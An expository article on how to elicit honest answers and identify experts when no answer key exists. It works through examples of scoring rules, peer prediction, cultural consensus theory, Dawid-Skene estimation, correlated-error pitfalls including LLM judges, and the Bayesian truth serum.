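# Identifying and rewarding expertise when answers cannot be checked

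## What it means to find experts without an answer key

Information elicitation without verification is a field of economics and computer science that studies how to get honest, useful answers from people when nobody can compare those answers with the truth. Sometimes no true answer is available, as with the quality of an essay. Sometimes checking is too expensive, or the outcome won't be known until decades after the forecast. The problem is harder when some respondents know more than others and the person collecting the answers cannot tell which ones do.

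Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, use the question "Which US state is closest to Africa?" to illustrate the problem. Most people guess Florida, but those who know or look it up answer Maine. Suppose a website pays each respondent for matching the answer of another respondent picked at random. Someone who knows the answer is Maine probably also knows that most others will write Florida, so she earns more by writing Florida herself. The website ends up with a nearly unanimous wrong answer and has no way to identify the respondents who knew the right one.

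The website's owner could want three things. She may want to rank the respondents so that she can hire the good ones again. She may want to pay them in a way that gets them to open an atlas and report honestly what they find. Or she may just want the answer, no matter who supplies it. A method that serves one of these aims often fails another. A flat fee gives respondents no reason to lie, but it also gives them no reason to open the atlas, and it doesn't rank them. A majority vote produces an answer without rewarding anybody for it.

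### Scoring forecasts against an outcome

When the outcome is eventually known, a proper scoring rule can reward both honesty and expertise. It pays for probability forecasts so that the forecaster earns the most, on average, by stating her true belief. The logarithmic rule pays ln *q*, where *q* is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. These scores are negative, but adding a constant turns them into ordinary payments without changing incentives.

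Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster's instruments put tomorrow's chance of rain at 0.8. If she reports 0.8, her expected score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Exaggerating to 0.95 lowers it to −0.64, and hedging to 0.6 lowers it to −0.59. A colleague with no instruments does best by reporting 0.5 every day, which gives an expected score of −0.69. If the instruments indicate 0.8 on half the days and 0.2 on the rest, the first forecaster averages −0.50 by reporting honestly, so the rule rewards her information as well as her honesty. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, in general, extra information never lowers an honest forecaster's expected score and raises it whenever it changes her forecast.

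Without a record of whether it rained, there is nothing to put into the formula. All that remains is what other people report.

### Scoring one report against another

A signal is the private information a person has about a question. In *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, Zhang and Chen (2014) use the example of a hotel guest who receives good or bad service. A common prior is the assumption that everyone starts from the same probabilities and differs only in the signals they receive. In the example, all guests agree before arriving on how likely the hotel is to be good, and on how often good and bad hotels provide good service. The posterior is the probability a guest assigns after her stay.

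Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser built the peer prediction method from these ingredients in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), a preprint of a 2005 article. In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A buyer has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the quality is high and 0.45 if it is low. A buyer who has a bad experience thinks less of the product, but she still gives a probability of 0.54 to the next buyer having a good one. Paying her for agreement would therefore push her to report a good experience.

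Under peer prediction, the operator of the rating site turns a buyer's report into a forecast of another buyer's report. If she reports "bad", he computes a 0.54 probability that the other buyer will report "good". If she reports "good", he computes 0.71. He then uses the logarithmic rule to score the forecast against the other buyer's actual report. A disappointed buyer scores 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69 on average if she honestly reports "bad", and 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75 if she falsely reports "good". She does best by telling the truth, provided the other buyer does too. A truthful equilibrium is a situation in which honest reporting is each person's best choice if the others are honest.

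The scores can also reward effort. A buyer who doesn't try the product does best to report "good", for an expected score of −0.656, while one who tries it and reports honestly averages −0.632. The difference is only 0.024, so the operator would have to multiply all scores by about 42 to make up for effort worth one dollar. This scaling preserves the incentive to be honest.

These scores rank knowledge poorly, though, at least on a single product. An honest buyer expects a score of −0.60 after a good experience and −0.69 after a bad one. Yet the bad experience is stronger evidence about quality, because it raises the probability of low quality from 0.5 to 0.79, whereas a good experience raises the probability of high quality only to 0.65. The buyer with the good experience scores better because her experience is the usual one and makes the next report easier to predict.

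The method also requires the operator to know the prior and the signal probabilities, and the operator's calculations must match what the raters believe. Miller and colleagues give the case of an economist on an interdisciplinary review panel who can also sense how the computer scientists will react to a proposal. She has no way to report this on the form, so she may do better by misreporting her own opinion to steer the operator's forecast. In *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) raise a related doubt about the guarantees for such mechanisms, which typically assume a short list of possible signals, whereas real people observe something richer and fit it into the available options.

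Mutual information gives a general measure of what these payments exploit. It measures how much knowing one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) ln [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The mutual information between two variables is zero if they are independent. Two buyers of Miller and colleagues' product have matching experiences 62.5% of the time, against 54.5% if their experiences were unrelated, which gives mutual information of about 0.015. Information monotonicity means that altering or discarding your own information cannot raise its mutual information with someone else's. A buyer who sometimes writes "good" after a bad experience can only lower the 0.015. This makes mutual information an attractive basis for payment, but it measures how reports relate to each other, not to the truth, so two graders who both look only at an essay's length will give reports with high mutual information.

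### When everyone gives the same report

The truthful equilibrium is rarely the only one. Suppose every buyer reports "good" without trying the product. A buyer who expects this earns ln 0.71 = −0.34 by also reporting "good" and ln 0.54 = −0.62 by reporting "bad". Nobody gains by deviating, and everybody earns more than the honest average of −0.63. In an uninformative equilibrium like this one, reports do not depend on signals, so the operator learns nothing. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, observe that truth-telling is typically not the equilibrium with the highest expected payoff in peer prediction. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, prove that any mechanism without verification has an uninformative equilibrium if each person chooses from a finite list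 of reports.

Such equilibria can exist without people reaching them in practice. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction mechanism. Participants played a real-time game repeatedly and did manage to coordinate. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this general type and judged the evidence that they make people more truthful to be limited and generally weak. He attributes this partly to complexity, since experimenters struggle to explain most of the mechanisms to their subjects.

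*Crowd & Prejudice* (Della Penna and Reid, 2012) applies the worry to the first aim, ranking. It imagines a professor who has teaching assistants grade exams and grades none herself. If the assistants expect rewards for agreement and suspect that their colleagues favour neat handwriting, even those who understand the subject have a reason to favour it too. The proof compares a crowd in which everyone is informed and honest with one in which everyone reports a shared prejudice unrelated to the truth, but whose answers happen to occur with the same frequencies. A rule that uses only the reports cannot distinguish the two, so if it approves the honest crowd it must also approve the prejudiced one. A small number of trusted labels is enough to tell the crowds apart, because people who report the prejudice will contradict those labels.

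### Two honest crowds with the same votes

The difficulty arises even when nobody behaves strategically. Suppose the world is in one of two states, A or B, which are equally likely at the start. Each respondent privately receives signal *a* or signal *b*, and the probability of receiving *b* is 0.1 in state A and 0.3 in state B. The true state is B, so in a large, honest crowd 70% report *a* and 30% report *b*.

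Bayes' rule gives the posteriors. After *b*, the probability of B is 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. After *a*, it is 0.7 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.4375. Asked to vote, the 70% choose A and are wrong, while the 30% choose B with fair confidence and are right. The measure of expertise here is the probability a person puts on the true state, and by that measure the minority is better informed. (Everyone drew from the same distribution, so on this one question "better informed" means luckier in the draw. A lasting difference in skill would need more questions to show itself.)

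The following change in the background probabilities leaves the crowd's responses the same but makes the opposite answer correct, so a minority's confidence is not enough reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

| | Minority right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of B | 0.5 | 13/22 ≈ 0.59 |
| Probability of *a* if A is true | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Probability of *a* if B is true | 0.7 | 49/130 ≈ 0.38 |
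| True state | B | A |
| Reports of *a* and *b* | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% |
| Posterior on B after *a* | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| Posterior on B after *b* | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An outsider who sees the votes and the confidence behind each one cannot tell which column she is in. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, constructed a pair like this, with different numbers, to prove that any rule based on votes and confidences can fail even if every respondent reasons perfectly. The columns differ in their prior and signal probabilities. The respondents know these probabilities but the outsider does not, so several methods also ask people to predict each other's answers.

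The usual defence of majorities is that agreement indicates a correct answer as long as individuals are right more often than chance, a condition that *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) states explicitly. This condition has to hold on the question at hand, not just on average across questions. Suppose many questions have the probabilities in the first column, with A true in half of them and B true in the other half. An individual votes correctly 60% of the time, but the majority of a large group chooses A every time and so is right on only half the questions.

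### What no payment rule can do, and what agreement buys

Waggoner and Chen ask whether some cleverer payment could do without background knowledge altogether. They consider rules under which the same reports always earn the same money, whatever the participants happen to know, and they prove that no such rule makes honesty strictly the best choice in every possible case. ("Strictly" matters, since under a flat fee honesty is as good as anything else.)

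Their proof places one well-informed person among people who know only the prior, so the others' reports follow the same pattern whatever the truth is. The informed person's payment depends only on her report and theirs. The report that pays best when her atlas shows Maine therefore also pays best when it shows Florida, and she has no positive reason to let her answer depend on the atlas. Waggoner and Chen conclude that the difficulty is precisely expert knowledge, the kind that other participants cannot corroborate.

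A designer can therefore either learn the prior and the signal probabilities and build them into the payments, as peer prediction requires, or give up on covering every case and assume that people's information has some particular form. Zhang and Chen show that even when the designer knows all these probabilities, honest reporting of signals cannot be strictly best unless each signal a person might receive leads that person to a different forecast of what the others received.

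Simple payments for agreement work fairly well in practice. In the ESP Game, two strangers see the same image and score points when they type the same word, and by 2013 the game had collected labels for over one hundred million images. Waggoner and Chen explain this by showing that payment for agreement has an equilibrium in which people report the best answer according to their common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. That answer is "dog" for a photograph of a dog, and it is Florida for the Africa question if people's common knowledge is a rough mental map of the Atlantic.

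Even a fact that everyone knows may go unreported. One of their examples, retold with cards, shows how. In a deck, 40% of the cards are red with a plain back, 35% are blue with a plain back, and 25% are blue with a marked back. Ann sees only the face and Bob only the back, and each earns a dollar if they name the same colour. When Bob sees a plain back, he thinks red is slightly more likely (0.53) and honestly says red. When Ann sees a blue face, she thinks the back is probably plain (0.58) and that Bob will say red, so she says red too. Ann now says red whichever face she sees, so Bob also always says red, even when the back is marked and both of them know for certain that the card is blue. Always saying "blue", the colour of most cards, would also be an equilibrium, but reasoning that starts from honest answers does not lead there.

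Waggoner and Chen see a use for agreement payments in eliciting expertise. A group of experts could play the game among themselves, since what is common knowledge among specialists may be valuable. This requires someone to have already identified the specialists.

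## Competence inferred from agreement across many questions

One way to find specialists is to ask many questions about the same subject and compare people's answers. People who know the answers agree because they all give the right ones, while people who guess agree only by chance. Tennis players, for example, should agree more about the rules of tennis than people who have never played.

Cultural consensus theory turns this observation into a calculation. Anthropologists and psychologists developed it for fieldwork in which the researcher knows neither the answers to her questions nor which informants to believe. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, assume that each question has one correct answer for everybody and that respondents answer independently. A respondent knows the answer to any given question with probability *D* and otherwise guesses evenly among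 the *L* options. They call *D* cultural competence, and it is their measure of expertise. They also assume that all questions are equally hard, so a respondent's *D* is the same for each one, although in their simulations the method tolerated fairly large departures from this assumption.

### The product formula

Two respondents with competences D₁ and D₂ give the same answer if both know it, which has probability D₁D₂. They also match if one knows it and the other guesses correctly, with probability [D₁(1 − D₂) + D₂(1 − D₁)]/L, or if neither knows it and their guesses coincide, with probability (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)/L. The sum simplifies to

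match rate = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

Solving for D₁D₂ gives the match rate corrected for guessing:

M₁₂ = (L × match rate − 1)/(L − 1) = D₁D₂

A single pair provides one equation for two unknowns, which isn't enough. A third respondent adds two more equations, M₁₃ = D₁D₃ and M₂₃ = D₂D₃, and only one more unknown. Multiplying M₁₂ by M₁₃ and dividing by M₂₃ cancels D₂ and D₃:

D₁² = (M₁₂ × M₁₃)/M₂₃

Suppose three people answer a long true-false quiz. Their accuracy can be estimated without an answer key from how often their answers match. Respondents 1 and 2 match on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Corrected for chance agreement between two options, these rates are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So D₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which gives D₁ = 0.8, D₂ = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and D₃ = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. Counting lucky guesses, the three respondents answer 90%, 80% and 70% of the questions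 correctly.

The competences then determine how much each person's answer should count. If respondent 1 answers "true" and the other two answer "false", the probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 when the statement is true and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 when it is false, so respondent 1's answer counts almost as much as the other two combined.

The square roots can also be negative. Competences of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 fit the match rates as well as the positive values do, but they describe people who choose the wrong answer more often than a guesser would. Romney and colleagues exclude negative values by assumption. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows the same ambiguity in a broader model with two possible labels. Reversing all the true labels and each annotator's error rates leaves the distribution of reports unchanged, so the analyst has to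 assume, for instance, that one particular annotator is right more often than wrong.

Three respondents are enough only if the match rates are exact. On a quiz of 40 questions, chance could easily lower the last rate from 62% to 55%, and D₁ would then be 1.24, which is impossible. In practice, researchers use more respondents and find the competences that best fit all the pairs at once.

Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-false questions of general knowledge. The competences estimated only from matches between students' answers correlated at 0.93 with those computed from the answer key. Weighting the students' answers by competence gave the right answer to every question but one, the false statement that the star of *Spartacus* was named Burton, which most students believed. A subset of four students, two strong and two weak, still produced 37 correct answers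 out of 40. In two university exams the correlations were 0.98 (60 students) and 0.89 (35 students). Exams suit this method, though, because what students learn on a course is mostly correct.

### Estimating each person's errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already treated a similar problem in medicine, where observers make errors in patient records and the true entries are unavailable. For each observer, their method estimates the probability of each answer she might record under each true condition, rather than a single competence. This detail helps because observers often make one kind of error more than another. If a doctor diagnoses an illness in 95% of the patients who have it and in 40% of those who don't, her answer of "ill" multiplies the odds of illness by only 2.4, while her answer of "healthy" divides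 them by 12.

Counting errors would be easy if the answers were known, and weighing the answers would be easy if the error rates were known. Dawid and Skene's procedure alternates between the two:

1. Guess the answer to every question, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count each person's errors.
3. Use these error rates to calculate a new probability for each possible answer.
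4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, letting an uncertain question count partly towards each answer.

For the three quiz respondents above, the majority vote is right 90% of the time. Measured against it, their accuracies appear to be 0.89, 0.85 and 0.77. The weaker two look better than they are because each helped to choose the majority answer. The next round gives 0.88, 0.82 and 0.72, and further rounds approach the true values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in a procedure that Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure".

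The procedure is guaranteed only to find a good fit to the reports. It assumes that errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, so that one doctor's mistake on a patient makes another's no more likely. If most of the initial guesses are wrong, it can settle on the reversed answers, which fit the reports equally well.

### Similarity to other people's decisions

A much simpler procedure is to calculate how often each person agrees with everyone else and pick those who agree most. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, tested this on two-option decisions in four datasets where later evidence or public records supplied the true answers. They measured expertise as the share of decisions a person got right, except in the two medical datasets, where they used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without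 cancer.

| Field | Decision makers | Cases | Rank correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer | 40 dermatologists | 108 images of skin lesions | 0.83 |
| Geopolitical forecasting | 90 forecasters | 94 events | 0.84 |
| General knowledge | 99 people | 1,000 questions about which of two cities is larger | 0.84 |

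Observing 20 to 30 decisions was enough to identify the stronger performers reliably. Groups of three did better under majority vote when their members made similar decisions, despite the common advice to seek diversity.

Why similarity predicts accuracy is clearest with a single comparison person who is right with probability *p*. Someone with accuracy pᵢ agrees with him when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement is pᵢp + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − p). For two people with accuracies pⱼ and pᵢ, the difference in expected agreement is

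(pⱼ − pᵢ)(2p − 1)

The second factor is positive if *p* is above one half and negative if it is below. If the comparison person is right 70% of the time, someone with 90% accuracy agrees with them on 66% of cases, and someone with 60% accuracy agrees on 54%. If the comparison person is right only 40% of the time, the figures are 42% and 48%, so the more accurate person looks worse. When the comparison is with many people, their average accuracy replaces *p*.

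Kurvers and colleagues think it reasonable to expect average accuracy above one half in many, if not most, problems of this kind. In their data, the people who decided correctly were also the ones who agreed most with others when the majority was right, but this relationship disappeared when the majority was wrong. Similarity therefore identifies people who do well overall, but it does not help find the person who is right when most are wrong, such as someone who knows that Maine is the state closest to Africa.

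### Consistency instead of agreement

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index avoids comparing people with each other. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that an expert must respond differently to different cases (discrimination) and similarly to similar ones (consistency). Their index is the ratio of the two:

CWS = variation between cases / variation between repeated judgments of the same case

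Suppose a teacher grades three essays twice, a month apart. She gives the first essay 4 and 5, the second 6 and 7, and the third 8 and 9. The numerator of her index is the variance of the three average grades multiplied by the number of repetitions, which is 4 × 2 = 8. The denominator is the average variance within each pair of grades, which is 0.5, so her index is 16. A colleague gives the same essays 4 and 8, 6 and 5, and 9 and 7. His numerator and denominator are both 3.5, so his index is 1. Given how much his grades change when he rereads an essay, his average grades differ no more than we would expect if he couldn't tell the essays apart.

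In two studies, Weiss and Shanteau found that the index distinguished experts from non-experts. It also works for a single judge, provided she can evaluate the same cases again without remembering her first answers.

A judge can have a high index and still be consistently wrong. A teacher who gives 8 and 9 to the worst essay and 4 and 5 to the best also has an index of 16. One who grades by the number of pages gives each essay the same grade twice, so the denominator is zero and the index is infinitely high. Weiss and Shanteau present discrimination and consistency as necessary for expertise and claim only "a partial definition" of it. A low index is therefore a reason to distrust a judge, but a high one is weak evidence of expertise unless something else shows that she is looking at the right features.

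### One answer key or several

If respondents share one answer key, their competence and chance should be enough to explain the table of corrected match rates. Romney and colleagues check this with factor analysis, which breaks the table into underlying patterns called factors. The first factor should be several times as large as the second, and every respondent should have a positive score on it.

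Romney and colleagues applied the check to interviews in a Guatemalan town about 27 diseases. For the question of which diseases are contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, and average competence was 0.82. For the question of which diseases need "hot" or "cold" remedies, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values on the first. Removing those 11 still did not produce a single dominant factor. The researchers concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

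In this analysis, the correct answers about contagion are what the townspeople collectively believe. That may be the right standard for an anthropologist, but a doctor who wants to know which diseases really spread must also assume that the shared belief is true. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) identifies this assumption as built into cultural consensus models. The same ambiguity remains in current applications such as *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which uses the theory to study language models and defines a respondent's competence as alignment with the group consensus.

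When the check fails, researchers can fit several answer keys. The model in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) estimates the number of keys from the data. It found 4.8 groups on average and outperformed the version with a single key. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to estimate a separate answer for each subgroup. It also estimates each annotator's competence, to preserve systematic disagreement between groups while discounting careless or random answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree, to avoid forcing their opinions into one majority answer.

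Using several answer keys makes sense for questions on which groups may legitimately differ, such as whether a joke is offensive. On a factual question, a group with its own key may just share a mistake, so the analyst must still decide which key is correct.

### A majority with the same mistaken teacher

Kurvers and colleagues observed that the high performers in their data gave similar answers, whereas the low performers made many different errors. The methods in this section depend on that pattern, which a shared source of error can reverse.

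Suppose three pupils learned a subject from one teacher, who answers 60% of true-false questions correctly. Each pupil independently gives the teacher's answer 90% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. A fourth respondent studied elsewhere and answers 90% of the questions correctly, independently of the others.

The teacher is right 60% of the time and each pupil follows her 90% of the time, so a pupil is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Two pupils match when both follow the teacher or both differ from her, which happens 82% of the time. The fourth respondent matches the teacher 58% of the time and a given pupil 56.4% of the time. The corrected match rates are 0.64 between two pupils and 0.128 between a pupil and the fourth respondent. The product formula gives each pupil a competence of √0.64 = 0.8 and the fourth respondent a competence of 0.128/0.8 = 0.16.

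| | True accuracy | True competence | Estimated competence | Average agreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pupil | 58% | 0.16 | 0.8 | 73.5% |
| Fourth respondent | 90% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 56.4% |

The estimates rank the respondents in reverse order of accuracy, with the best last. Decision similarity gives the same ranking, even though every respondent is right more than half the time. Average accuracy above one half guarantees the correct ranking only if errors are independent. Kurvers and colleagues simulated groups whose members partly followed an opinion leader and found that similarity still predicted accuracy in almost all scenarios. However, they warn that this relationship can fail when correlations differ between subgroups, as they do here.

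The method gives the pupils such high estimated competences that any two of them outweigh the fourth respondent, so the inferred answer is always the pupils' majority answer. That answer is right on 59% of the questions, while the fourth respondent, whom the method ranks last, is right on 90%.

The one-factor check doesn't detect the problem either, because the four estimates reproduce every match rate exactly and are all positive. The factor they measure is knowledge of the teacher's answers. Dawid and Skene's model also fits perfectly with the teacher's answers in place of the truth, assuming that "true" and "false" are equally common and the teacher errs equally on both. The reports would look exactly the same if the teacher were always right, the pupils were 90% accurate and the fourth respondent were 58% accurate. Distinguishing that case from the actual one takes a few questions with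 known answers, as with the teaching assistants who favour neat handwriting.

### Looking for dependent errors

The usual form of the one-factor check requires the first eigenvalue, which measures the size of the first factor, to be more than three times the second. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applied this check to panels of four personas for each of 20 countries, with the same language model playing all four personas in a panel. Every panel passed, and the median ratio was above 22 for both models tested. The check is suitable for the paper's purpose, which is to show that the personas share a coherent view. But a high ratio cannot count as independent confirmation from four people when one model produces all the answers.

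Some kinds of dependence can be detected. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) calculates classifiers' accuracies on the assumption that their errors are independent, and treats impossible results as a sign that the errors in the test were not. Impossible results are accuracies outside the range from 0 to 1 or ones that involve the square root of a negative number. The competence of 1.24 in the 40-question quiz would count as such a sign, although chance alone produced it. This check would not detect the mistaken teacher, since 0.8 and 0.16 are possible values.

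*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) relies only on logical consistency, without assuming independence. Two judges who give different answers to a true-false question cannot both be right. If they disagree on 43.6% of questions, as a pupil and the fourth respondent do, they cannot both be more than 78.2% accurate. Anyone who requires 80% accuracy from every judge therefore knows that at least one of these two falls short, but not which one. Judges who share all their errors never disagree, so they never set off the alarm.

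Another approach is to design the panel so that independence is more plausible. The method in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) needs at least three groups of annotators whose errors are independent between groups, but it allows any dependence within a group. The three pupils would form one group, and the researcher would have to find two more groups with different teachers. The paper recommends keeping human annotators from seeing each other's labels and giving language models different prompts, because a quirk in a shared prompt can cause the same error in all their labels. It also proposes a diagnostic test for independence and warns that annotators can each be highly accurate without their errors being independent.

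Other recent methods model the dependence directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) allows for correlations between pairs of judges, and *JABER* (2026) jointly estimates whether an existing label is correct and whether a persistent bias affects several judges. Much of this work responds to errors that language models share, which can make nine judges worth about two independent votes, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) indicates. These statistical methods can correct for shared bias if their assumptions distinguish it from shared knowledge. In the teacher example, the match rates do not distinguish the two.

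### Respondents who know how the ranking works

All these calculations rely on honest answers. Romney and colleagues' informants had little reason to lie about measles, but a respondent who wants to be hired again has a reason to answer as she expects others to. If the fourth respondent learns what the teacher taught and copies it on every question, her match rate with each pupil rises from 56.4% to 90%. Her estimated competence rises from 0.16 to 1, the highest possible, while her accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. Paying respondents for agreement gives them the same incentive. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index is even easier to game, since anyone can score well by choosing an easily measured feature and judging every case by it.

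Crowd workers now all have access to language models, and *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) examines those who submit a model's labels as their own. In one comparison, GPT-4's labels had more mutual information with human labels than two experts' labels had with each other, so a ranking by agreement could favour the workers who copied. The paper proposes that the operator obtain her own labels from a language model and measure only the agreement between workers that those labels do not explain. When her labels came from the same model the cheating workers used, the remaining correlation between a copied label and a human one was consistently weaker than between two human labels. When the models differed, copied labels often kept a significant correlation with human ones, so the method works best if the operator can guess which model the workers are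 using.

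## The Bayesian truth serum and its ranking of respondents

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that can rank a respondent first when she knows something that most others don't, whereas ranking people by agreement would put her last. The method works from a single multiple-choice question. Each respondent chooses an answer and estimates the percentage of respondents who will choose each answer, which is called a meta-prediction. An answer scores higher when it is more common than people predicted, so an answer that 30% of respondents chose can score higher than one that 70% chose.

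Unlike peer prediction, the truth serum doesn't require the operator to know the prior or the signal probabilities, because the respondents' predictions provide the information he lacks.

### The two parts of the score

Let xₖ be the share of respondents who choose answer *k*, and let yₖ be the share that one respondent predicts for it. The operator also needs gₖ, the geometric mean of everybody's predictions for *k*, which he gets by averaging the logarithms of the predictions. A respondent who chooses answer *k* receives the sum of two scores:

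information score = ln(xₖ / gₖ)

prediction score = Σ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ), summed over all answers *j*

The information score is positive if answer *k* is more common than predicted and negative if it is less common. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

In the earlier A/B example, the true state is B, and signal *b* has probability 0.1 in state A and 0.3 in state B. A respondent who holds *b* assigns probability 0.75 to state B and predicts that 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 25% will answer *b*. A respondent who holds *a* assigns probability 0.4375 to state B and predicts 18.75%. The geometric mean of these predictions is 20.4% for *b* and 79.3% for *a*.

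| | Holders of *b* (30%) | Holders of *a* (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Information score | ln(0.3/0.204) = 0.384 | ln(0.7/0.793) = −0.125 |
| Prediction score | −0.006 | −0.037 |
| Total | +0.38 | −0.16 |

The two groups' total scores, weighted by each group's share of the crowd, sum to zero: 0.3 × 0.377 − 0.7 × 0.162 = 0. The better-informed minority gains the points that the majority loses.

### Why honest answers pay

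A person's own signal is evidence about other people's signals. Someone who holds *b* expects *b* to be fairly common, and she knows that people who hold *a* will predict a lower share for it. She therefore expects *b* to be more common than the crowd predicts. The same reasoning applies to someone who holds *a*, so each person expects the crowd to underestimate how common her own answer is.

In this example, both kinds of respondent expect a higher score from answering honestly. If the state were A, only 10% would answer *b*, and the information score would be −0.66 for *b* and 0.11 for *a*. A holder of *b* doesn't know the state, so she expects 0.75 × 0.38 − 0.25 × 0.66 = 0.12 from answering *b* and −0.07 from answering *a*. A holder of *a* expects 0.01 from answering *a* and −0.20 from answering *b*. His honest answer gets a negative score in state B, but it was still his best choice given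 what he knew.

Prelec proved that honest answers and predictions form a truthful equilibrium, in which any lie lowers a respondent's expected score, under four conditions:

- The respondents share a common prior.
- There are very many of them.
- Once the true state is fixed, their signals are independent and have the same probabilities for everyone.
- People with different signals make different predictions.

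The number of respondents needed depends on the prior, which the operator doesn't know, so he can't be sure he has enough.

### From the score to the ranking

Prelec also proved that the total score ranks respondents by the probability they assign to the true state. *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) gives a detailed proof, which reduces to a few lines of algebra. P(j|k) denotes the probability that a respondent with signal *k* assigns to another respondent having signal *j*.

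1. A holder of *k* predicts P(j|k) for each answer *j*. Her prediction score is Σ xⱼ ln P(j|k), minus a term that is the same for everyone.
2. A share xⱼ of the crowd holds signal *j* and predicts P(k|j) for answer *k*. Her information score is therefore ln xₖ − Σ xⱼ ln P(k|j).
3. The sum of the two contains the ratio P(j|k)/P(k|j). Ann holding *j* while Bob holds *k* is as likely as the reverse, so by Bayes' rule this ratio equals P(j)/P(k), where P(j) and P(k) are the prior probabilities of the two signals.
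4. After this substitution, the only part that differs between respondents is ln[xₖ/P(k)]. In a very large crowd, xₖ is the probability of signal *k* in the true state. By Bayes' rule again, xₖ/P(k) equals her posterior on the true state divided by its prior probability, and that prior is the same for everyone.

The result is

score = ln(posterior on the true state) + a term that is the same for everyone

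Because the scores sum to zero, the common term must be the negative of the crowd's average log posterior. In the example, the log posteriors on B are −0.288 for holders of *b* and −0.827 for holders of *a*, and the average is −0.665. Subtracting the average gives scores of 0.377 and −0.162, as before. Step 3 works only if the two scores have equal weight, since otherwise part of the ratio is left over.

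This ranking separates the two crowds that an outsider could not tell apart by their votes and confidence. The second crowd has different prior and signal probabilities, and the true state is A.

| | Minority right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of *b* | 30% | 30% |
| Share of *b* that holders of *b* predict | 25% | 54% |
| Share of *b* that holders of *a* predict | 19% | 44% |
| Score of holders of *b* | +0.38 | −0.57 |
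| Score of holders of *a* | −0.16 | +0.24 |

Both crowds gave the same answers, but everyone in the second crowd expected more people to answer *b* than actually did. The operator can also use the same two questions to choose an answer instead of ranking people.

### Which other mechanisms rank this way

Cvitanić and colleagues call this property posterior ranking and ask which truthful mechanisms have it. With two possible signals and two states, honesty alone is enough. Let D_B be how much more a holder of *b* earns than a holder of *a* when the state is B, and let D_A be the same difference when the state is A. In a very large crowd, anyone who imitates the other group simply gets the other group's score. A holder of *b*, who puts 0.75 on B, must not gain by imitating holders of *a*:

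0.75 D_B + 0.25 D_A > 0

A holder of *a*, who puts 0.4375 on B, must not gain by imitating holders of *b*:

0.4375 D_B + 0.5625 D_A < 0

If D_B were −1, the first condition would require D_A to be above 3 and the second would require it to be below 0.78. If D_B were zero, D_A would have to be both positive and negative. So D_B must be positive, which means holders of *b* score higher when B is true.

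With more than two states, the proof also assumes posterior locality, which means that in equilibrium a respondent's score depends only on the probabilities that she and the others assigned to the true state and on how common each signal is, not on how she divided the remaining probability among the false states. Cvitanić and colleagues prove that every truthful mechanism with this property ranks respondents by their posteriors. They also remark that without such a ranking, people might prefer not to learn about the true state before they answer.

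A further theorem shows that the score must be a logarithm of the posterior when there are three or more states, under additional assumptions about how smoothly the scores vary and how they respond to other people's posteriors. If the scores also sum to zero, they have the same form as the truth serum's. Cvitanić and colleagues construct an exception with extra polynomial terms, so the additional assumptions are needed.

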